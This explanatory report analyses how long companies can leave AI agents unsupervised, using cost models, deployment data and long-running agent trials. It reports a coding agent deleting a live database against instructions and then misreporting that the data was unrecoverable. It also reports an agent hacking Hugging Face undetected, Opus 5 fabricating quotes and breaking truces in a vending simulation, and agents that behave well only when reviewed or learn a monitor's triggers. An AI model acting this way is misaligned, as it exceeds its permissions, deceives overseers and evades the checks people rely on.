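Errors can also cause more errors. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's recent mistakes help to predict its next ones. They used logs of coding agents, with 52 incidents in 78 test sessions, and 950 runs of a benchmark. In both, a model that included earlier incidents predicted better than one that didn't. The evidence is exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors are provisional. But Young had noticed something similar in computers, where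 failures clustered because people wrongly thought they had fixed the cause, though he left this out of his formula.

If errors do cluster, a fixed interval is wasteful. The company should check again soon after a mistake and wait longer as the agent keeps working without one. Yan and colleagues trained a controller to decide when a human should take over and when to hand control back. In simulations, the controller did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. A company that worked this way might eventually leave an agent alone for a month, but only after many shorter intervals without trouble.

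### What a review costs

Reviewers usually need longer to check more work. If a review costs a fixed amount *c* plus *k* for each hour of the agent's work, the hourly cost becomes

*c*/*τ* + *k* + *λLτ*/2.

The company pays *k* however often it reviews, so *k* doesn't affect the best interval. Only the fixed part of the review cost does, such as the time it takes a reviewer to open the files and remember what the agent was doing. If the fixed part is $17 of a $100 review and the rest depends on the amount of work, the best interval is about 8 hours rather than 20. If there were no fixed part, the company would gain nothing by waiting and should check continuously.

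If software cuts the fixed cost of a review by three-quarters, the best interval between check-ins halves, so better review tools lead to more frequent check-ins. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. With the existing display, participants missed small but important errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

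The best interval also changes when reviews can miss errors. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the general version of this problem. In the simple model, if each review has a 50% chance of catching any given error, the average error lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval falls from 20 hours to about 11.5. But reviewing more often doesn't help if reviewers keep missing the same kind of error.

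Reviews could instead become much more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper, people's limited capacity to verify work becomes the main constraint on economic growth. If so, companies will have better uses for a reviewer's time, and *c* will rise. But even a tenfold rise would lengthen the best interval only from 20 hours to 63. With the original agent, a review would have to cost about $130,000 for the best interval to be a month.

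### Automated monitors

A monitor that stops the agent as soon as it makes a mistake prevents damage without using anyone's time. If it catches 99% of errors immediately, only one error in 100 gets through, and the company can review every 200 hours. Limits on what the agent can do have a similar effect. For example, a spending cap that reduces the damage from $50 an hour to 50 cents an hour also allows 200 hours between reviews.

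Scheduled reviews may not be worth having if something else reliably exposes every error. Suppose customers always complain ten hours after the agent overcharges them. If each error costs $500 and the agent makes one every 100 hours, the company loses $5 an hour without reviews. A review every 20 hours would raise the total cost to $8.75 an hour, because most errors would have come to light anyway. In this model, scheduled reviews save money only if errors would otherwise stay hidden for longer than the best interval between reviews. Relying on errors to come to light without reviews is probably the easiest way for a company to go months without a scheduled check-in, but it works only for mistakes that somebody is bound to notice.

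A monitor built from a similar AI model may share the agent's blind spots. In a cost model posted on an online forum in February 2026, an AI checker that would catch 90% of failures if its mistakes were independent of the agent's catches only 45% when their mistakes overlap moderately. The forum author assumed this overlap and knew of no measurements of it. In the review model, a monitor that caught 90% of errors would extend the interval between check-ins from 20 hours to 63, while one that caught 45% would extend it only to 27.

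False alarms also shorten the time between check-ins, because an alarm that brings a person to look at the agent is itself a check-in. If false alarms come at random, about once a month on average, only 37% of months will pass without one.

How much human help a system needs can depend less on its accuracy than on whether anyone can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that wanted fewer check-ins would choose the second system, even if it were slightly less accurate.

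### Errors that nobody can undo

A review on Friday can't recover money that an agent sent to a fraudster on Monday, so the company has to prevent such errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because some errors are irreversible and reviewers often can't detect errors from the output alone.

In the cost formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), handing a decision to a person costs more but avoids the risk of the agent making a mistake. This implies that a company should involve a person only when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the extra cost of asking. If asking costs an extra $10 and a mistake would cost $50,000, a person should approve any decision with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong. An agent that makes one such decision a week will have a check-in every week, however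 rarely the company reviews its other work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that unreviewed errors can spread through later unreviewed actions. If an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, each review costs *r*, and an unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, the average cost per action is

*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *β* measures how strongly errors spread. Without spreading, the company should review everything if *h* is greater than *r* and nothing if it is smaller. With spreading, the best share is (*r*/*h* − 1)/(2*β*), up to a maximum of 1. When *β* is 1.5 and the harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the company should let about 78% of actions through and review the rest. It should stop reviewing altogether only if the harm is below a quarter of the cost. The formula is a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data, but it shows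 why an agent can be safe enough to leave alone for most actions and still not for all of them.

It may be cheaper to take away the agent's ability to do the damage. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, then wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the data. Yan and colleagues cite this case and regard permissions as the first line of defence, with human supervision for the risks that remain. If an agent can't delete the database, nobody needs to watch for that mistake. But each restriction rules out some useful work. For example, an agent that can't sign contracts has to ask a person to sign them.

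### Paying for failed attempts

The forum model estimates when a company would save money by giving an agent a whole task and reviewing each attempt, rather than how often to check on the agent. It assumes that computing costs $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person, and that reviewing an attempt, even a failed one, takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the work. At $150 an hour, review adds $30 for each hour the task would take a person, or 63% of the total cost.

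The success rates come from Hamilton's curve with a *k* of 0.7. An agent with an 80-hour horizon would succeed at a 160-hour task about 32% of the time, so the company would pay for about three attempts per success. Each success would cost around $23,500, barely less than the $24,000 it would pay a person. Even if computing were free, the agent would still need to be reliable. If each review takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, the agent has to succeed more than one time in five to save any human labour.

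The post projected that horizons would reach 80 hours in June 2028, starting from five hours and doubling every seven months. That date now looks late, since on the faster recent trend agents would reach 80 hours around the end of 2026. The model also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, but in practice a person can often finish or repair it.

Splitting a task into pieces and reviewing each one makes it much cheaper. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would cost about $11,700 per success on an 80-hour task if someone reviewed only the finished work. With a review after each of eight pieces, the same task would cost about $5,000 plus the cost of coordination, because a failure would waste ten hours of work rather than 80. The saving comes from the reviews, since splitting alone would make success less likely. Under the forum model, if ten fresh agents each did a tenth of a 160-hour task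 and nobody checked between them, the chance that all ten would succeed is 2.6%, compared with 16% for one agent that did everything.

People get a similar benefit from intermediate checks on tasks that take minutes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that schedules when an agent asks its user to confirm its progress. The program weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work that followed. In a five-step example, it schedules one check after the third step and another after the fifth, because the last two steps are fairly reliable. In a test with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and cooking tasks, checking partway through cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. In an earlier study with eight people, users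 were happy with fewer checks when the agent was accurate.

A company can still make more money per job by skipping reviews and letting customers find the failures. In the forum model, this raises the profit on a typical delivery from about $3,300 to $8,500. But agents work fast, so customers soon see several bad results and some leave. Even if only 10% of customers leave after a month with a bad result, a company that reviews its work will have made more in total after about 15 months. The author didn't fit these figures to data on real customers. The effect would be much weaker for a company that sells each customer one audit a year, or uses agents only for its own internal work, because nobody would react to the failures so quickly.

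### Agents that behave better when they expect a review

So far we have assumed that the agent's mistakes are accidents that don't depend on when the company checks. Economists who study delegation also consider workers who slack off or cheat when they don't expect an inspection. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that checks the product quality of a firm that cares about its reputation. The regulator should inspect at fixed times if it mainly wants information, but at random times if it mainly wants to make the firm work hard, because a firm that has just passed a scheduled inspection knows it can relax for a while.

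American aircraft, for example, are inspected on a fixed schedule, with a basic check every 400 to 600 flight hours. Airlines can wait that long partly because they have their own reasons to keep planes safe. But restaurants could clean up just before a scheduled hygiene inspection, so inspectors tend to visit at random.

A company that trusts its agent to make only honest mistakes can therefore review it every Friday. If it suspects that the agent behaves well only when it expects a review, it should review at random times. This costs more because the average wait from an error to the next review is a whole interval rather than half of one. In the simple model, the best average interval falls from 20 hours to 14, and the total cost rises by 41%. Random timing helps only if the prospect of a review influences the agent, as it influences a firm that wants a good reputation.

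When the regulator wants inspections both to provide information and to motivate effort, the best policy is to leave a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection and then inspect at random times. A company could similarly leave its agents unchecked for a month after each review, if it were confident that they wouldn't take advantage of the gap.

### When a month would pay

A company that wants to minimise its costs should choose monthly reviews only if it expects to lose no more from a month of unreviewed work than it spends on a review. If a review costs $100, the expected loss can be at most $100 a month. Monitoring and spending limits can help a more reliable agent meet that condition. Suppose its errors become ten times rarer, a monitor catches 90% of the rest immediately, and spending limits reduce the damage from each remaining error from $50 an hour to just under $4. Together,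 these changes reduce the expected damage about 1,300-fold, which makes a month the best interval, though none of them is extraordinary on its own. Any irreversible actions must also be rare or outside the agent's permissions.

The owner must also have little to gain from seeing the work and changing its direction. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake, but about once every 90 days it produces something that would make the owner want a different goal if they saw it. If each hour spent on the old goal wastes $10, the owner should still look about every nine days. Monthly reviews would make sense only if the owner's goals were much more stable or work on the old goal wasted much less money.

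The company also needs to know how reliable its agent is. If it thinks the agent is equally likely to average one error every 15 years or one every 18 months, the average of the two rates gives a best interval between check-ins of under two weeks. To be 95% confident of the lower rate, one error every 15 years, it would need to see about 44 years of agent work without an error. A company with 1,000 agents could collect that much in 16 days, but someone would have to check the work carefully enough to know it was free of errors. Identical agents might also share a weakness that none has run into yet.

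Even when a month is the best interval, reviewing every week costs only about $250 a month more for each agent. Most managers with one or two agents would probably pay that for peace of mind. If errors were ten times as common as expected, weekly reviews would be cheaper than monthly ones, at about $660 a month compared with $1,100, including losses. However, a company with 1,000 agents could save about $3 million a year by switching from weekly to monthly reviews, and it would be better able to measure its agents' reliability and build good monitors.

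If automated monitors do most of the checking, it becomes less clear what "unsupervised" means. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that monitoring should direct people's limited attention to the cases that need it, while a named person still makes the final judgement. It also warns that a person may technically be involved but see too little, arrive too late or have no power to stop the agent. A monitor can have full access to the agent's actions and the power to stop it, but run for weeks without any person involved.

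An automated check doesn't count as a check-in, because no person inspects the work. An agent that competently pursues one goal for a month, under an automated monitor that raises no alarms, has therefore shown that it can persist for a month without human supervision. The monitor still matters a great deal for the risk of takeover, because an agent with a harmful plan would have to get past it on every action, which could be harder than getting past a tired human reviewer at the end of the week. But if the monitor shares the agent's blind spots, or the agent can learn what triggers it, a month without alarms is very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

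## How long companies leave agents alone today

Few companies seem to leave agents alone for anything close to a month. In Claude Code, a typical stretch of work lasts less than a minute, and the longest runs companies have described last a few days. But people are checking agents' work less carefully than they used to, so some of it may go without an effective check for much longer than a single run lasts.

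### How long Claude Code works before it stops

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which drew on millions of interactions. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it timed each run, or *turn*. Other companies' agents call Claude through Anthropic's API, where Anthropic could see only individual tool calls. It sampled 998,481 of them.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, one turn in a thousand would last at least 30 days by about the middle of 2028. But the 99.9th percentile started to fall in mid-January. Anthropic suggests the drop may be due to a wave of new users and the end of the holidays, when people had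 been working on hobby projects.

Two other datasets give similar results. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding sessions from real users, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records from companies that track their programmers' output with Jellyfish's software.

| | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| SWE-chat | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
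| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish counts every turn as at least a minute, so the true median turn may be shorter. Its figures give little support for its claim that new models extend the longest runs. The 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. It jumped above 150 minutes while people were trying out Opus 4.7, then settled at around 90.

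People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. More often, they waited for the agent to finish and then told it what to correct.

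Among the API tool calls, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The figures also don't measure how long agents work unsupervised, because someone might look at the work ten seconds after a tool call with no human involved, or a month after.

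Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Together with the short turns, this suggests that most people work alongside Claude Code rather than giving it a job and leaving.

### Could agents already be left alone for longer?

Anthropic thinks that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It has three pieces of evidence. First, the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if turn length depended only on the models' abilities. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Third, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that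 take a person nearly five hours, but the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

The last comparison makes the gap look too large, because METR's five hours are human working time. An agent that works three and a half times as fast as a person would need about an hour and a half, only twice as long as the 42-minute turn. Someone who wanted an 80% chance of success rather than 50% would have to choose a much shorter task. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as METR has generally found, the agent would work for only about 14 to 21 minutes, which the longest turns already exceed.

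The figures from Anthropic's staff aren't strong evidence of an overhang either, since the models improved over the same months. Staff may have intervened less because the agent got better, in which case they were using its new abilities. The smooth growth is better evidence, as it suggests that habit and trust, as well as ability, limit the longest runs. But it concerns only one turn in a thousand. Most turns are probably short because the jobs are short, such as a bug fix that takes 40 seconds, and not because users are holding the agent back.

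Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy in other ways too. An agent that splits a job among several copies of itself finishes sooner, so turns can get shorter as people delegate more. Long turns can also consist mostly of waiting. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for automated tests and other checks to finish, and another that had only run a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

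Jellyfish also found that the longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as ordinary turns. But they lasted around 90 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute. Customers may not mind, because running an agent for longer costs little.

Finally, Anthropic's data on turn lengths cover only interactive sessions. They leave out agents that start on a schedule with no user present, which are the most likely to work alone for a long time.

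### The longest commercial runs

The longest commercial runs anyone has described in detail are at Monks, an advertising agency owned by S4 Capital. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reported in October 2026 that some of its agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, and that large projects can take several days. The work is mostly coding on the agency's own software. Staff first write detailed requirements, then several agents divide up the work, test their code against the requirements and review each other's changes.

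Wesley ter Haar, Monks' chief AI and revenue officer, said that coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. His job is partly to sell the agency's AI services, and Digiday gives no independent count of errors. The agents were also working on Monks' own software, so any mistakes would mostly affect Monks. The agency expects to move more slowly with clients' work. An unnamed client is due to hand its social media work to the new system early next year.

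Monks used to plan its projects in two-week blocks. Ter Haar said that "the two weeks are now two days with agents working nonstop". So the agency can review two weeks' worth of work much sooner, even though the agents run for longer without supervision. This fits the case for short review cycles. Monks is discussing whether to slow its staff down, because people are tempted to let an agent "just go do it" when they should be contributing their own ideas.

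Its clients want to know which models do the work, what the agents were asked and how they reasoned. A few want a registry of every agent so they can switch each one on or off, track its spending and rate its work. None of these demands sets a time between check-ins. A client with a good registry could leave an agent alone for a month or look at it every hour. But the demands suggest that clients want to be able to find out what an agent has done and stop it, and few would bother with that if they never meant to check.

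Other companies leave agents alone overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that try to improve test results and hand over finished changes for review by morning. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes.

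Some agents have been in service for months, but people review their work often. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight of Holloran's software projects. The agents fix failed tests, update dependencies and build features he requested the night before. They submit their changes as pull requests (proposals to change the shared code), which he reviews and merges. The deployment has lasted five months, but the agents probably go only about a day without supervision. Even Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for agents that last "days, weeks, or months", lists human approvals among the things such agents wait for (*Long-running agents*).

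Monks' longest runs would have to be perhaps ten times longer to last a month, and nothing in ter Haar's account suggests that the agency wants this. He talks about extending the agents to other work, such as social media, where they would wait for a trend to take off or a post to do badly and then respond. Such agents could stay in service for years while each job took minutes.

### Reviews are getting thinner

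*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-written code. The company responded mainly by having people review less of it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

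The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 50%. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

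The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

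The first row understates the change because the total number of pull requests also roughly tripled. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number with no human review must have grown about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention. Throughout the period, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

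Less review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures would miss many defects and any gradual increase in the cost of maintaining the code. The company lost little by dropping the old reviews if they rarely caught anything, but if they mainly caught weaknesses in the code's structure, it may not notice the harm for years.

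Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also said they felt pushed to review faster, and that the size and number of AI-written changes strained their attention, which led to shallow or missed reviews. One said they could produce five pull requests a day but that review held them back.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents directed by staff at Anthropic, which builds them, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,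 2026) instead describes the 80% as the share of delays caused by waiting for a person. Either way, people are often the slowest step, so Anthropic has a strong reason to want agents that need less human input.

One way to save users' attention is to stop asking them to approve individual actions. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default, and Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. A separate AI classifier now checks each action in this mode and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

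People's approvals weren't providing much protection. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

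Checks on larger decisions can be weak as well. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. When a judgement call came up, the experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The merits of the options can't explain the high agreement, because the choice was random. A manager who meets an agent every Friday and accepts its recommendations may therefore be giving it more freedom than weekly meetings imply.

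These results support Gwern's worry that overseers under pressure will approve decisions without properly checking them. But they don't show agents working towards one goal for months. At the company with the doubling target, each unreviewed pull request was a separate piece of work and usually a small one, with a median of 61 changed lines in April 2026. Even a thousand of these are more like the invoice agent's work than the shipping agent's.

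### What rules and suppliers require

Rules on human oversight can require a person to check a system at fixed intervals, or only to be able to step in. The second kind doesn't limit how long an agent runs. The EU's AI Act takes this approach. Its article on human oversight requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and stop them, but it doesn't set a general timetable for checks.

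Anthropic prefers the second kind of rule. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that policymakers should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains from lighter rules, but the 97% approval rate supports its point. However, someone who can intervene may not know that they need to, like an accountant who has a stop button but hasn't noticed the wrong tax heading.

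Some products don't offer even that much control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found that Perplexity's Comet and the agent made by Browser Use gave people no way to intervene once a task had started. On some business platforms, people could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who is slightly worried about one invoice agent will hesitate to shut down all the others too, which may be why some of Monks' clients want a separate switch for each agent.

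Financial controls make companies review their payments at regular intervals, usually when they close their accounts each month and when they are audited each year, whether a clerk or an agent made the payments. This limits how long some errors can last, but nobody has to inspect the agent itself, and auditors usually test only a sample of transactions. An insurer could require more by covering an agent's mistakes only if somebody reviews its work every month. The review would then be worth much more to the company than the errors it caught, because the insurance would depend on it.

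At the moment, suppliers' decisions may have a quicker effect than any of these rules on how long agents work unsupervised. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it removed many check-ins without customers having to ask. It initially left the setting off for large businesses to give their administrators time to review the change.

AI suppliers can also restrict agents' freedom. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after one of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent kept operating for days before OpenAI realised, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. The pause affected OpenAI's own training rather than its customers' agents. But a company that gives an agent a three-month goal depends on its supplier to keep the model running under the same conditions throughout, and a supplier may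 not do so if it has just had an accident.

### Why the intervals are short

Companies might keep intervals short because their agents are too weak to be left alone, because they prefer to stay involved, or because rules require it. The reasons why Claude Code's turns end give some evidence about the first two. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by their cause, and published the most common ones:

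| Why Claude stopped | | Why the user interrupted | |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
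| To get approval | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

About half of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice or clarify a request. A more capable agent could guess better what the user wanted, but it couldn't know a preference the user hadn't formed yet. Nearly a quarter of the stops were to request access or approval, which the user could have granted in advance. About half of users' interruptions happened because Claude lacked information, had made a mistake or had got stuck, and better agents should need fewer of these. Only 5% of interruptions came from users changing their minds, but most turns end within a minute, and users would surely change their minds more often over three months.

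Anthropic's later figures also suggest that people care more about an agent's direction than about its individual actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Plans are worth reading because a bad one can waste hours. So people might happily stop approving each action and still want to discuss the plan every week.

At the start of 2026, weak agents were clearly a large part of the reason companies didn't leave them alone for long. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman in February that most successful agents still needed frequent check-ins or had narrow, well-defined tasks. He said that an agent that gets 95% of its steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, said that for most business processes, making an agent reliable often wasn't worth the work. Breeanna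 Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, thought agents could do more than most people let them, but less than the hype suggested.

Agents have since improved, and most of the people Goldman interviewed would have found Monks' two-day runs hard to imagine. This is evidence that companies lengthen runs from minutes to days when agents become good enough, but not that they will extend runs to a month, because a two-day run already covers work that used to take two weeks.

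Rules probably explain the least so far about how long companies leave agents alone. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and most software companies can set their own review policies. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its review to AI within months and later began approving some changes automatically. Rules may matter more in medicine, law and finance, but so does the difficulty of checking the work. Anthropic notes that anyone can run a program to see whether it works, while checking a legal or medical judgement can take considerable effort.

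Companies may review their agents' work because they prefer to, or because the agents aren't yet reliable enough to leave alone. To tell which, one would need to see whether companies still review agents every week after months with almost no serious errors. Few agents have been in use that long. After five months, Holloran still merges every pull request himself, but none of his competitors has stopped doing so either.

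## What happens when agents run for weeks or months

Some agents have worked on one project for days or stayed in service for months, but no agent in the best-known trials has gone a month of real time without human contact. Agents have run a business alone for a year only in simulations, which take much less than a year to run.

| Trial | Clock time | Human contact |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's research agent | 10 days | One person, once a day |
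| Vending-Bench 2 | Perhaps one to two weeks for a simulated year | None during a run |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | Frequent, with a check before every purchase |
| Andon Market | Over five months | Frequent, with staff monitoring every interaction |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Up to weeks per run | Limited internal use, under monitoring |

### Ten days on a research problem

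*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the software company Salesforce that reproduced a published result about reinforcement learning. Developers can speed up this kind of training by training a model partly on attempts by an older version of it. According to the published result, training collapses if those attempts are too old, but a statistical correction keeps it stable. The agent found the same with a small model and a large one.

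A clock ran for eight days and woke the agent 211 times, about once every 55 minutes. Each time, the agent read its notes, decided what to do next, gave jobs to other AI sessions and updated the notes. It ran about 40 experiments and used 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) in its budget.

The run lasted ten days, but a person checked in daily, so the agent worked unsupervised for only about a day at a time. It escalated to that person 25 times, or two or three times per visit. Nijkamp and colleagues don't say what each escalation was about. Their rules reserved certain listed types of decisions for the person, and nine such decisions came up. Work that kept failing review also went first to a more capable model and eventually to the person.

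It would help to know why the agent escalated. If it was mostly asking for permission, the person could have given that in advance. But if it needed someone's judgement, a month alone at the same rate would have left about 75 questions unanswered. The agent saved and reused the person's answers, though, so it may have needed to ask less often over time.

The agent supervised its own workers much more closely than the person supervised it. Three worker sessions had tried to train the large model on a single machine and ended up at 958 seconds per training step, without knowing why it was so slow. The agent then wrote six hypotheses and sent one worker new instructions every 30 minutes, and the time fell to 180 seconds. Separate AI sessions with no memory of earlier conversations reviewed the agent's plans and evidence 30 times and made seven critical findings. One session noticed that a model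 could pass a test without solving the task.

Written reminders didn't always work. One worker stopped watching a job before it had finished, which could leave a machine idle until the agent next woke up. The agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The problem went away only when the software prevented workers from stopping early.

Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that the ability to keep going without forgetting comes from the software around the model, not from the model. One successful run can't show this, because there is no run without the software to compare it with. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much the model and the software each contribute. The task was also easier to stay on than most business goals, because the target result was known from the start.

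The agent lost its working context 47 times and resumed from its notes each time. This is encouraging, but an agent with a 6% chance of losing something important at each reset would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 47 without a loss. A month at the same pace would involve about 141 resets. Even with a 1% chance of loss at each reset, the agent would have only about a 25% chance of getting through the month without losing something important.

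### A year in simulation

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI can run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench and later a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

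*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that each run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. A model writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would take 7 to 12 days to produce that many. The simulated suppliers also reply as soon as the simulation reaches the right date, so the agent never waits weeks for a real answer.

Nobody helps the agent during a run. It can see only 69,000 tokens at a time, and its own output would fill that space roughly 870 to 1,450 times, so it has tools for notes and reminders. A good result therefore shows that an agent can keep a business going through far more resets than in the Salesforce trial, though in a world whose surprises Andon Labs designed.

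Newer models have beaten the scores of 2025's models. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, compared with $3,591 for GPT-5.2 and $5,478 for Gemini 3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in August 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from a different version, called Arena, in which several agents compete.

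Human check-ins may be worthwhile even for an agent that can run alone for a year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the single-agent version, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's result. If a skilled person's advice closed a tenth of that gap, it would be worth about $5,500 a year, or $460 for each monthly conversation.

 

Opus 5 made its money partly by mistreating suppliers and competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the Arena runs it invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 once identified that fixing prices might break American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals.

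Agents that behave better may earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 then moved back towards the earlier models' behaviour. These are too few models to establish a general trade-off, and the simulation's instructions stress profit. A company could give its agent different instructions, but it would still have to check whether the agent followed them.

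### Project Vend

Agents running real businesses have had much more help. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a business.

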